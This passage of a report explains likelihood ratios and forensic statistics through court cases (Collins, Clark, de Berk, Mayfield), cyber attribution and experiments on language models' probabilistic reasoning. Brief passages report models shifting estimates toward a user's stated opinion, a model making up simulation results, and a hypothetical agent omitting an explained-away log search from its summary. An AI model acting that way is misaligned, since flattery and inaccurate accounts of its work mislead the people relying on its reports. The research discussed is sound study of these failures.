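| B (0.9 for attacks, 0.8 for the rest) | 0.66 | 2.06 | 0 | 2.06 |
| C (0.5 for both attacks and two harmless alerts, 0 for the rest) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Like the Brier score, Cllr separates A from C, which expected calibration error (ECE) does not. Cllr also penalizes extreme mistakes far more heavily, since a single confident error among 1,000 cases can raise ECE by at most about 0.001 but can raise Cllr by any amount.

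The base rate also affects the two measures differently. Cllr averages true and false matches separately and weights the two averages equally, so it doesn't depend on how common attacks are in the test set. This makes systems easier to compare, but a good Cllr is a poor guide to how many alarms will be false. For example, a detector that is right about 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless events, and reports LRs of 99 and 1/99 accordingly, has an excellent Cllr of 0.08. But if one event in 10,000 is an attack, 99% of its alarms will be false.

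In the iPhone study, 167 of the 171 pairs of activities had a Cllr below 1. The worst pair was train against tram, at 1.02, of which 0.94 was discrimination loss and 0.08 calibration loss. Better calibration would hardly help with this pair, because the phones record nearly the same data on trains and trams. The study also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of LRs. XGBoost classified 86.2% of cases correctly, compared with 85.0% for the model McCarthy and colleagues chose, but its average Cllr was worse, at 0.76 compared with 0.50.

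A good test result applies only to cases like those tested. When the researchers tested the system on a phone model missing from the training data, Cllr rose by 0.04 on average and by 0.19 for the worst pair. The increase was usually small, but the phones were all iPhones carried by cooperative volunteers. Someone who wants to mislead an investigator may change the data much more than a different phone model does.

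Suitable test data can be very hard to find. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) discusses this problem for experts who judge whether a particular person wrote a disputed text. If the text is a threat, comparable threats may be scarce or inaccessible, and nobody has defined how similar the substitutes must be. The way an expert pairs texts by different authors can also systematically change the likelihood ratio (LR). Barlow and colleagues add that there is no agreed standard for a good Cllr, beyond the fact that a value of 1 is uninformative.

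### Objections to likelihood ratios

The best-known critics are Lund and Iyer, two statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), they argue that the LR in Bayes' rule must be the decision maker's own, so decision theory gives a juror no reason to multiply a personal prior by an expert's LR. They want experts who do report an LR to show how much it varies across all reasonably defensible models and assumptions.

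Their argument also covers the alternative proposition, that someone else did it. This includes many possible culprits, so the probability of the findings has to be averaged over them, weighted by how plausible each culprit is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trace appears in 80% of group X's attacks, 40% of group Y's and 1% of those by each of 99 other groups. If the 100 rivals are equally plausible, the trace has an average probability of 1.4% under the alternative, and the LR for X is about 58. If Y accounts for half the plausibility and the other 99 share the rest equally, the average is 20.5% and the LR falls to 3.9. The LR therefore depends on how prior probability is divided among the alternatives.

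Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call the main objection a straw man because they agree that jurors must form their own view and say nobody has ever proposed otherwise. An expert explains the likelihood ratio (LR) and is cross-examined, and the jury can then accept, reject or modify it. In their view, there is no "true" LR from which an expert's figure could deviate, and calibration and validation studies show whether the figures are appropriate. They also say that testing an LR under different assumptions is already good practice.

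This reply is persuasive for a courtroom, where someone can question the expert. It is less persuasive for an automated security system that multiplies one supplier's LR by a prior from elsewhere. Lund and Iyer object to this practice, and nobody cross-examines the system. The validation studies that Gittelson and colleagues rely on are also much easier to run for DNA than for hacking groups.

An LR can mislead even more if the analyst leaves out a serious alternative. In the example above, an analyst who forgot group Y would compare 80% with 1% and report an LR of 80. ENFSI points out that both propositions in a pair may be false, and that the LR provides no information about any third possibility. A vague alternative does not solve this problem. Both ENFSI and the Regulator warn that a simple denial, such as "he had nothing to do with it", may produce the largest possible LR.

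A third dispute concerns LRs based on poor data. In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal allowed an appeal against a murder conviction that rested partly on shoeprints. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, reconstruct the expert's calculation. The pattern on the sole appeared on 20% of the shoes forensic laboratories had examined, so the expert gave it an LR of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. After also accounting for size, wear and damage, the expert reached an overall LR of about 100. In the report, the expert wrote only that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for a match and did not show the calculation.

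Under cross-examination, the expert also said that the maker had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole over roughly a decade, while British shops had sold some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. The periods differ, but dividing the second figure by the first would give the pattern alone an LR of about 380. The choice of population could therefore change the strength of the same match more than seventyfold.

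The court criticised the hidden calculation and ruled that footwear experts should not use LRs or other formulas. It thought they could say that a shoe "could have made" the mark, and sometimes give a firmer opinion based on experience. Redmayne and colleagues welcomed the demand for openness but not the ban. "Could have made" is true of any shoe with that sole, however common, and jurors may take it to mean "probably made". Separate LRs for pattern, size and wear also let a second expert check each step. In a later case, *R v Dlugosz*, the Court of Appeal declined to exclude expert opinions on DNA merely because they lacked statistics. The Regulator's sliding scale of precision seems a sensible compromise, since it keeps the logic of the LR but allows exact figures only where the data support them.

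Finally, readers may not understand the numbers. Morrison, Bali and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that presented LRs to lay people. Some experiments asked participants for their odds before and after seeing the evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the LR that participants had in effect used. People usually gave larger LRs more weight, but the pattern across studies suggests that they may only distinguish whether an LR is above or below a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. The type of evidence also mattered in one study, where participants responded differently to LRs of 100 and one million for DNA, but not for shoeprints.

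Readers can also misinterpret conclusions stated in words. ENFSI warns that they may take "weak support" for one proposition as support for the other. The review could not determine which format works best, partly because none of the studies tested phrases like those on the Regulator's scale. Trained readers also make mistakes. *Communicating LR-conclusions in forensic reports* (Sjerps and Ypma, 2024), a presentation from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, reports that its authors very often see the transposed conditional, whether a conclusion uses numbers or words. The institute adds a warning to reports on database searches, where there may be no other evidence against the person who matches.

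### How analysts state attribution today

US intelligence agencies use a different system. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives seven terms for how likely something is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
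| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

ODNI's terms express posterior probabilities, whereas the forensic scales describe only the strength of the evidence. If the prior is 1 in 100, evidence that the Regulator would call "more probable" under a proposition leaves the proposition itself somewhere between "very unlikely" and a "roughly even chance". ODNI tells analysts to assess plausible alternatives but does not ask them to separate the prior from the evidence, so a reader who disagrees with the prior cannot replace it.

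The directive treats confidence separately from likelihood. An analyst's confidence reflects the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. By this standard, an AI agent's "confidence of 0.90" is a likelihood. It doesn't show whether the agent searched a month of complete logs or only read the alert. *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* (Garzoni, 2024) reports that analysts also disagree about whether the likelihood terms suit attribution, because attribution concerns something that has already happened.

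Outside the intelligence agencies, practice has been less uniform. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study for Microsoft, examined a varied selection of well-known attacks and found no standard method for assessing the evidence and no universal measure of confidence. Investigators also used different names for the same groups. The study is nearly ten years old, and its cases were not chosen to be representative. Governments have not clearly done better. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a Stiftung Neue Verantwortung study of public accusations by states, found that states gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances.

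How certain an accuser needs to be depends on what action the accusation will be used to justify. In *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, Jeremy Davis argues that international law wrongly demands more certainty for the milder response. A state that takes countermeasures short of force must in effect be right beyond reasonable doubt, while one that uses force in self-defence need only have been reasonable. Davis proposes a preponderance of the evidence for countermeasures and the stricter "clear and convincing evidence" for self-defence.

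Standards of proof such as preponderance of the evidence are thresholds for the posterior probability, so the strength of evidence they require depends on the prior. A preponderance is usually taken to mean a probability above 50%. If 150 groups are equally likely to be responsible before the evidence is considered, the likelihood ratio for one of them against the rest must exceed 149 to meet that standard. Reaching 95% would require a likelihood ratio of more than 2,800.

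### A likelihood ratio for "group X did this"

The forensic standards indicate what a defensible likelihood ratio would need, although they do not bind a security company that publishes its conclusions outside court.

| Input | Draft for group X | Is it available? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions | X carried out the intrusion; another group did; another group did and imitated X | Yes, once analysts agree who belongs to X |
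| Probability of the traces if X did it | Share of X's operations that leave them | Partly |
| Probability of the traces if another group did it | Share of other groups' operations that leave them, with and without imitation | Mostly missing |
| Relevant population | Every group able and willing to attack this victim at the time, weighted by plausibility | Missing for groups that nobody has catalogued |
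| Validation data | Intrusions whose culprits are known from evidence other than the traces | Scarce |
| Prior | How likely X was before anyone considered the traces | Left to the decision-maker |

The possibility that another actor imitated X needs its own proposition, because imitation makes traces of X more probable even if X is innocent. *Stateless Attribution* includes a case of this kind, a false-flag attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde.

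Analysts often define a group by the tools and methods that several intrusions have in common. If a tool helped to define group X, then X's known operations will nearly always contain it, and the first probability in the table will be close to 1 because of how the group was defined. Validation can be circular in the same way, since a system that learns from published attributions may match them closely by relying on the same traces, without identifying the real culprits. Confessions, convictions or seized servers would provide a more independent way to check its answers. The test cases should also include incomplete logs, deliberate imitation and groups missing from the training data.

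The largest gap is in the frequencies. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue lists techniques that a group has used but not the share of its operations that used them. Even a careful count would support only modest LRs. Suppose that X always leaves a certain trace, and that analysts find it in none of 50 independent intrusions by other groups. The true rate among other groups could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence, so the LR could be as low as 17. If 150 groups were equally likely before considering the trace, an LR of 17 would give X a probability of about 10%. Establishing an LR of at least 1,000 would take about 3,000 such intrusions without a match. Those intrusions would also have to resemble the case under investigation, and old ones may not, because groups change their tools.

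Without these data, an analyst who followed the Regulator's guidance could either choose a phrase from the verbal scale and state that it rests on experience alone, or list the possible explanations and state that the list does not measure the strength of the evidence. When there is only one proposition, the Regulator advises against calling findings "consistent with" it, because they may be just as consistent with another.

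## Court cases in which statistics misled

Faulty statistical reasoning has helped to imprison several people whose convictions were later overturned. Because courts record their evidence and reasons, outsiders can often find the step at which a case went wrong and see why reviewers missed it. Famous cases cannot show how common such errors are, because they became famous when someone exposed the error. Nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed or how many trials used statistics correctly.

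### Six traits in Los Angeles

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Brooks saw a young woman with blond hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, a married couple who fitted the description, but neither witness could firmly identify them.

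At the trial, the prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, under which the probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then proposed a probability for each trait. *A Conversation About Collins* (Fairley and Mosteller, 1974) reproduces the list.

| Trait | Prosecutor's probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
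| Man with a moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968).

The court found no evidence for any of the six probabilities and no proof that the traits were independent. For example, men with beards usually have moustaches too. Fairley and Mosteller describe a larger overlap, between being an interracial couple and the other traits. A couple made up of a blond woman and a bearded Black man is almost certainly interracial, so the factor of 1/1,000 for interracial couples mostly repeats what the other traits imply. Leaving out that factor changes the combined probability from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 12,000.

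They also offer a more charitable reading, in which each probability depends on the traits below it in the table. One driving couple in 1,000 is interracial, one in ten of those couples includes a bearded Black man, and so on up the list. Multiplying would then be correct, although the numbers would still be guesses. The prosecutor could have replaced the guesses with a rough estimate by counting cars near the scene and noting how often the traits occurred together.

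The court also argued that the Collinses might not be the only matching couple even if 1 in 12 million were right. Suppose that N couples could have been at the scene, that each has all the traits with probability p, and that m = N × p. Given that at least one such couple exists, the probability that there is another is:

1 − m ÷ (e^m − 1)

With 12 million couples, the expected number of matching couples is 1 and the probability of a second match is 42%, which the court gave as about 41%. Fairley and Mosteller object that this figure holds only for about 12 million couples, although the court itself had said that nobody could determine the number of couples. With 250,000 couples, the probability falls to 1%.

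Neither calculation gives the probability that the Collinses were guilty. Bayes' rule does, if every couple was equally suspect beforehand, the guilty couple certainly had all the traits and there was no other evidence:

| Couples who could have been there | Share with all the traits | Probability of a second matching couple | Probability that the Collinses did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 42% | 50% |
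| 250,000 | 1 in 12 million | 1% | 98% |
| 250,000 | 1 in 12,000 | almost 100% | 5% |

Removing one redundant trait therefore turns a strong case into a very weak one. An analyst who attributes an intrusion can make the same mistake by multiplying the frequencies of a keyboard layout, a time zone and the language of the code comments, because a programmer's home country could explain all three.

The traits were also uncertain. Brooks could not say whether the woman had a ponytail, and Malcolm said he had shaved off his beard before the robbery. The court added that the driver might have worn a false beard. Fairley and Mosteller quote a critic who thought the prosecutor's list described the defendants better than it described the robbers. An analyst attributing an intrusion would do the same by choosing a suspected group first and then listing whichever features of the intrusion fit it, including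 features that an imitator could have planted.

### Two deaths in one family

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, Christopher at 11 weeks in 1996 and Harry at 8 weeks in 1998. In 1999, a jury convicted her of murdering both, by a majority of 10 to 2. The jurors had heard that the chance of one cot death (a sudden infant death with no known cause) was 1 in 8,543, and that the chance of two in the same family was 1 in 73 million.

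The figure of 1 in 73 million comes from squaring the chance of one cot death, about 1 in 8,500. Squaring treats the two deaths as independent, but brothers share parents and a home, so an undiscovered cause of one death may also be present for the other. If a family that had lost one baby had a 1 in 100 chance of losing the next (an invented figure), the chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 850,000. The Court of Appeal, in *Clark, R v* (2003), thought it very likely that 1 in 73 million greatly exaggerated how rare two such deaths in one family are. It noted that a programme to help parents after a cot death would be almost pointless if the figure were right.

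Even a correct figure would have given the jury only half of the comparison it needed, because double murder by a mother is also very rare. Suppose that two natural deaths occur in 1 family in 73 million and two murders in 1 family in 500 million (an invented figure). If these are the only two explanations, the probability of murder is 13% before anyone considers the medical evidence. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, use the case to illustrate the transposed conditional. A listener can easily mistake "the probability that both babies died by innocent means" for "the probability that Clark is innocent".

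The prosecution also listed seven similarities between the deaths. For instance, the babies were about the same age, and their mother had been alone with each when he became ill. The Court of Appeal dismissed five of the seven. Young babies spend much of their time alone with their mothers, so being alone with the mother would also be common in natural deaths, and its LR would be close to 1. The other two similarities, signs of earlier abuse and of recent injury, depended on disputed medical findings.

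Undisclosed test results decided the appeal. Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined both babies, had sent samples from Harry for microbiological tests, which detected *Staphylococcus* bacteria and white blood cells in the spinal fluid. Williams discounted the results and never disclosed them to the lawyers or the other doctors, even when jurors asked about blood tests on Harry. The court described his approach as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it", but accepted that he honestly believed both deaths were unnatural.

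In 2003 one expert told the judges that infection could have killed Harry, and another disagreed. The judges found both experts impressive and quashed the convictions, because a jury that knew of the results might have acquitted. They could not uphold the verdict on Christopher separately, because the two findings of murder were not independent: Williams had first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection and changed his opinion only after Harry died. The judges added that the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal if the lawyers had argued it fully.

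The judges in an earlier appeal, in 2000, had already agreed that the jury should not have heard the statistics in that form. They upheld the convictions because the remaining evidence seemed overwhelming. But they did not know about the tests either, since the record they reviewed did not include them.

Both mistakes have close equivalents in security. A faulty backup program could easily make a harmless server set off the same rule two nights in a row. If 1 harmless server in 1,000 sets off that rule on any given night, the two alerts may look like a one-in-a-million coincidence to an analyst who treats them as independent. The undisclosed tests correspond to a log search that an AI agent explained away and left out of its summary. Another agent that reads only the summary lacks that evidence, as the judges did in 2000.

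### A nurse's shifts

Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, was already the subject of gossip about her childhood and personality when a child in her care died suddenly in 2001. Her hospital then looked for earlier deaths and resuscitations during her shifts and classed several as suspicious. Investigators did the same at other hospitals where she had worked. A court sentenced de Berk to life imprisonment in 2003, and an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders in 2004. She was innocent, and a court acquitted her at a retrial in 2010.

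Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who advised the court, made the statistical case against Lucia de Berk. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the data. The bottom row shows the p-value for each ward, the probability that at least this many incidents would fall in her shifts if incidents were spread randomly across shifts.

| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 |
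|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| p-value | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 73 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers multiplied the p-value for the children's hospital by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have attracted suspicion, and got about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied this by the other two p-values to get 1 in 342 million, the figure that appeared in the newspapers.

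The product of several p-values is not a p-value. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of an innocent nurse who works on 100 wards, with an ordinary record and a p-value of about one half on each. Multiplying these p-values would give a probability of about 1 in 2^100, so the nurse would look guiltier with each new ward. Fisher's method, a standard technique, corrects for this by comparing the product with the products that chance alone would generate.

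Later calculations gave very different results:

| Method | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| Elffers's product | 1 in 342 million |
| All three wards pooled | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Fisher's method on Elffers's three figures | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Red Cross Hospital only, wards pooled | 1 in 260 |
| Red Cross Hospital only, wards kept separate | 1 in 45 |
| All three wards, with nurses differing in their incident rates | 1 in 49 |

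The pooled figure and the last one come from Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, and the Red Cross figures come from Meester and colleagues. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) says that Fisher's method would have given 1 in 1,000, but the method does not give that result for the three figures Elffers multiplied.

Correcting the multiplication still leaves a probability below one in a million. Two other changes matter much more. Meester and colleagues left out the children's hospital because its data had raised the suspicion and so could not also be used to test it independently. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong kept all the data but dropped the assumption that every innocent nurse has the same incident rate. Nurses decide when to call a doctor, for example, and some may call sooner than others.

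The 1 in 49 is best read as a test of how fragile the original figure was. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong describe the variation between nurses in their model as modest, but it implies that in two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs, one nurse's incident rate is at least twice the other's. They knew of no research measuring the real variation.

### Selecting incidents after suspicion has formed

None of these calculations can correct the flaws in the data. "Incident" had no formal definition, and much of the record came from the memories of staff who knew whom investigators suspected. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts. One incident first attributed to her turned out to have happened during her holiday, and it then no longer counted as an incident. According to Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, several medical experts classified events as suspicious explicitly because she had been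 present.

A few omissions could have created most of the effect. The record shows no incidents during the 887 shifts on the children's ward when de Berk was absent. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong calculated that if people had forgotten or relabelled eight incidents, fewer than one per hundred of those shifts, the probability of so many incidents on that ward falling in her shifts by chance would rise from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1,889.

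Green and colleagues illustrate the same bias with an invented example. A ward treats 1,000 patients a year, and 100 of them die. The next year 200 die, perhaps because the patients are older or there are fewer staff. A new nurse happens to have started that year but played no part in the deaths. If pathologists class 10% of deaths as suspicious in both years, the count of suspicious deaths rises from 10 to 20. If they know about the nurse and class 5% of the earlier deaths but 15% of the later ones as suspicious, the count rises from 5 to 30, so the risk of a suspicious death appears to have grown sixfold instead of twofold. A test of whether the share of suspicious deaths changed gives a p-value of 0.59 with consistent judgments and 0.007 with biased ones.

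In a security team, this happens when someone reopens the history of a suspected account and relabels its old file transfers as "data theft" without reviewing identical transfers by colleagues. An AI agent could do the same if its instructions name the account under investigation. The number of relabelled events then seems to confirm the suspicion that led to the relabelling.

In 2004 the appeal court said that statistical calculation had played no part in its verdict. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong argue that the court still reasoned statistically, but informally. It needed firm proof of only one or two murders, and it treated the others as proven because so many incidents in one nurse's shifts seemed very improbable. Experts no longer had a calculation to challenge. When the toxicological evidence for the central death failed, the argument for the other deaths failed too.

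Another attempt to quantify the case shows how much depended on the toxicological evidence. The econometrician Aart de Vos started from a prior of 1 in 100,000 and multiplied it by four likelihood ratios: 1/2 for the lack of a confession, 50 for toxic substances in two patients, 7,000 for the incidents and 5 for a diary entry about a "compulsion". This gave a probability of guilt of about 90%. Meester and colleagues considered the numbers hard to justify. Changing the likelihood ratio for the toxic substances to 1 and keeping the others reduces the probability to 15%.

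The selection of incidents is also disputed in the case of Lucy Letby, an English neonatal nurse whom juries convicted in 2023 and 2024 of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Critics object to a chart that showed her on duty at every incident the prosecution listed, and in February 2025 an international panel of doctors reported finding no medical evidence of murder. But the prosecution also relied on medical experts and on Letby's handwritten notes, and the Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal in 2024.

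### A fingerprint from a large database

After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI searched its fingerprint database for a print found on a bag of detonators. The search returned the prints of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and FBI examiners declared a match. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody. The FBI then examined the prints of another man, Ouhnane Daoud, withdrew the identification and apologised, according to a review by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

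The same office had investigated the causes in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). As Forensic Resources summarises one finding, the database was so large and the search so powerful that it could find a confusingly similar print from the wrong person. A database search looks for the most similar prints, so any innocent people it returns have prints that resemble the one being searched. An examiner used to suspects identified in other ways, such as by a witness, may not expect an innocent person's print to be so similar. Mayfield's print did resemble the one from Madrid, but the examiners overlooked "important differences", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006).

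Later checks should have caught the mistake. Mayfield was a convert to Islam, and according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Report faults FBI in train bombings investigation*, the inspector general concluded that his religion had probably made the examiners more reluctant to reconsider. A person's religion doesn't affect their fingerprints, but once it influences the examiner, the fingerprint match is no longer independent of the suspect's background, and anyone who cites both as evidence counts the background twice.

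Green and colleagues cite experiments that found a similar effect. Fingerprint examiners were less likely to declare a match if they had heard that the suspect had a solid alibi. Knowing a colleague's conclusion can also make a second opinion less valuable, because the two opinions are no longer independent.

An analyst who attributes malware to whoever wrote the most similar sample in a huge archive also risks picking a lookalike. If a second AI agent then checks the result, telling it the group's name weakens the check. The Adversary in the rebecca.blake investigation avoided part of this problem because it did not see the Strategist's reasoning, but both roles ran on the same language model.

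### What investigators should know, and when

Green and colleagues make eight recommendations, of which blinding is perhaps the most useful for security teams. They want a lead investigator who knows the whole case to give experts such as toxicologists and pathologists only the information relevant to the question each has to answer. For example, a pathologist would decide whether a death was suspicious before learning whether the suspect had access to the patient.

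Many forensic pathologists in the United States oppose the proposed limits because they believe that any part of the context may be medically relevant. In Clark's case, the Court of Appeal similarly wanted pathologists to hear the competing explanations before a post-mortem, since the examination alters the body and may destroy evidence that could have been used to test an explanation they learn about later. The court's view is partly compatible with the proposal, because a pathologist can know the possible causes of death without knowing who was on duty.

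The court's practical objection is much weaker for computer logs. Reading a log does not alter it, so a security team can give one copy to an analyst who knows the context and another to an analyst who does not. The second analyst would judge whether a file transfer was unusual without knowing that the account was suspected. Names and times can still reveal the context, and removing them may also remove evidence.

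Green and colleagues also recommend guidance from experts independent of both the suspect and the employer. Hospital managers may find it easier to blame one employee than to admit that their own staffing decisions raised the death rate. An IT department has a similar interest in blaming an attack when the other possible cause is its own faulty update. A company that sells security software may benefit from finding attackers.

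Investigators should also account for other causes before blaming a person. In another of the report's invented examples, a nurse works mostly in the mornings, when more patients die. The link between the nurse and the deaths has a p-value of 0.017 if investigators ignore the time of day and 0.378 if they allow for it. An administrator who always works on the night of the weekly software updates could come under suspicion in the same way.

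Green and colleagues also recommend that experts report the size of an effect along with its p-value, and explain that a p-value is not the probability of innocence. They wrote this advice for cases of suspected medical misconduct and left it to others to decide whether it applies elsewhere.

### Where alerts differ from trials

A security team judges far more cases than a court does, so it can check thousands of its judgments against later evidence and measure how often it is wrong. The number of cases also makes striking coincidences routine, as with chance matches in a large catalogue. Green and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 events fall at random over a year, there is a 93% chance that at least one day will have eight or more.

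Most decisions about alerts are also easier to reverse than a prison sentence. An analyst can reopen a closed alert or restore a blocked account within minutes, and so can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than a criminal court would require. But reopening an alert does not bring back stolen data, and a government that has publicly accused another state cannot easily withdraw the accusation. The court cases are therefore a closer parallel for public attribution than for triage.

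The greatest difference is that intruders try to hide. Green and colleagues advise that if a careful investigation finds no supporting evidence where one would expect some, this may count strongly against the theory of misconduct. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a guilty person would leave traces. Suppose a full search of the logs finds further traces in 80% of real intrusions and never in harmless cases. An empty search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and cuts the odds of an attack to a fifth. If intruders erase those traces half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 and the odds fall by 40%.

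De Berk's judges regarded her as an especially cunning murderer, partly because she had left no sign of how she had killed many of the patients. By that reasoning, neither finding evidence nor failing to find it could count in her favour. The same argument is more plausible, and so harder to resist, when the suspect is a skilled hacking group. An analyst can guard against it by estimating, before searching for evidence, how often such a group would leave none.

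## Experiments on how language models use base rates and repeated reports

Researchers who test language models can often measure how far a model's probability estimate is from the correct one, which a court can seldom do for its own estimates. They write puzzles in which they know the base rate, the reliability of every report and the links between reports. A short program calculates the right answer, and the researchers can put similar questions to a model thousands of times. Some models largely ignore the evidence in these puzzles, while others give the correct probability to within 0.001.

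### Neglecting the base rate and updating too little

A model can misuse a base rate in two opposite ways. The earlier burst of mail logins should have raised the probability of an attack from 1% to 8%. A model that ignores the base rate assigns equal prior probabilities to an attack and harmless activity, and outputs 90%, while a model that updates too little stays close to 1%.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2024 models on pairs of questions that differed only in a detail meant to bias the answer. On questions of judgment, the detail moved answers by an average of 2.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B, 4.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. These shifts are modest, but each average combines base-rate questions with questions about irrelevant numbers, sunk costs and attachment to the status quo, so it doesn't show how much the models neglected base rates.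 Prompts meant to reduce bias made these judgments slightly worse, although they greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose whichever option came first.

*Represented but misread* (2026) measures the use of base rates more directly. Models read what share of the texts an AI had written, then judged whether an AI had written a given text. Under Bayes' rule, the study's change in that share should have multiplied the odds by about 16, an increase of about 2.8 in natural log odds. This is roughly the effect of raising the share from 20% to 80%. Models that had not yet been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reacted too weakly. After post-training, five of six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount on the log scale, which multiplies the odds by between about 40 and more than 50,000.

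These five models gave the base rate too much weight, whereas the classic error is to neglect it. But post-training also made their answers more extreme in response to the texts themselves, so part of the excess was general overconfidence. Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 shifted less when the sentence about the base rate was phrased differently, although they still overreacted.

In longer tasks, models also update too much at some points and too little at others. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested models on searching for the best laboratory conditions over several rounds of experiments. The models overwrote most of their prior beliefs after the first results, and their later updates were closer to the right size. In repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first and then became too small, according to *Why Do LLMs Struggle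 in Strategic Play?* (2026). In a long investigation, an agent might ignore the base rate after the first odd log line, or keep an early theory after the evidence points against it.

The user's opinion can also distort how a model updates. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the prior probability of an outcome, the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurred, the probability of the evidence if it did not, and the posterior probability. They then calculated from the first three numbers what the posterior should have been, which tests a model's consistency but not its accuracy. Some models updated too much and others too little. Models also gave an outcome a higher probability when the user said they expected it, and for most models that already updated too much, this made the error significantly larger. A user's opinion is some evidence, so Atwell and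 colleagues also attributed the same opinion to a third party to see how much of the shift was due to sycophancy. The tasks concerned conversations, morals and cultural norms, but a security analyst who writes "this looks like a break-in to me" could have the same effect on an agent.

### Reasoning, tools and training

Models make far fewer mistakes if they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented proteins so that models could not rely on memory. Each model received the prior probability of eight protein classes, a full description of how each class behaves in six laboratory tests, and the test results as they came in. Without reasoning, each of five open models ended up giving the true class, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian program that chose its own tests. With reasoning switched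 on, Gemma-4-31B matched the program.

In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, so it made up results or used crude approximations. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal program. Someone reviewing an AI verdict with a precise probability could therefore check the agent's records for a calculation that it actually ran.

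Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. When the questions came in separate conversations, the answers broke rules like this more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. A triage agent that opens a new session for every alert could likewise give two related alerts incompatible probabilities.

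In a real SOC, an agent may have to learn the base rate from past cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of past cases with known outcomes and asked about a new one. In the simplest version, the cases had no distinguishing features, so the models only had to read the base rate off the list. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort made no errors in this version or when the cases had one feature, and neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high effort. Errors appeared as the number of features rose to three and then five, mainly in the probabilities. Part of this error may come from how the models interpreted the task, because the prompt did not say how the features combined.

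An agent can estimate a probability correctly and still choose the wrong action. Suppose that missing an attack costs 99 times as much as investigating a false alarm. The agent should then investigate any alert with more than a 1% probability of being an attack, so if it correctly estimates 8% but closes the alert, it has made a mistake. Sun and colleagues tested the choice of action separately by giving GPT-5.5 both the probability and the costs. The model reliably chose the right action with medium reasoning effort, but did so only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning.

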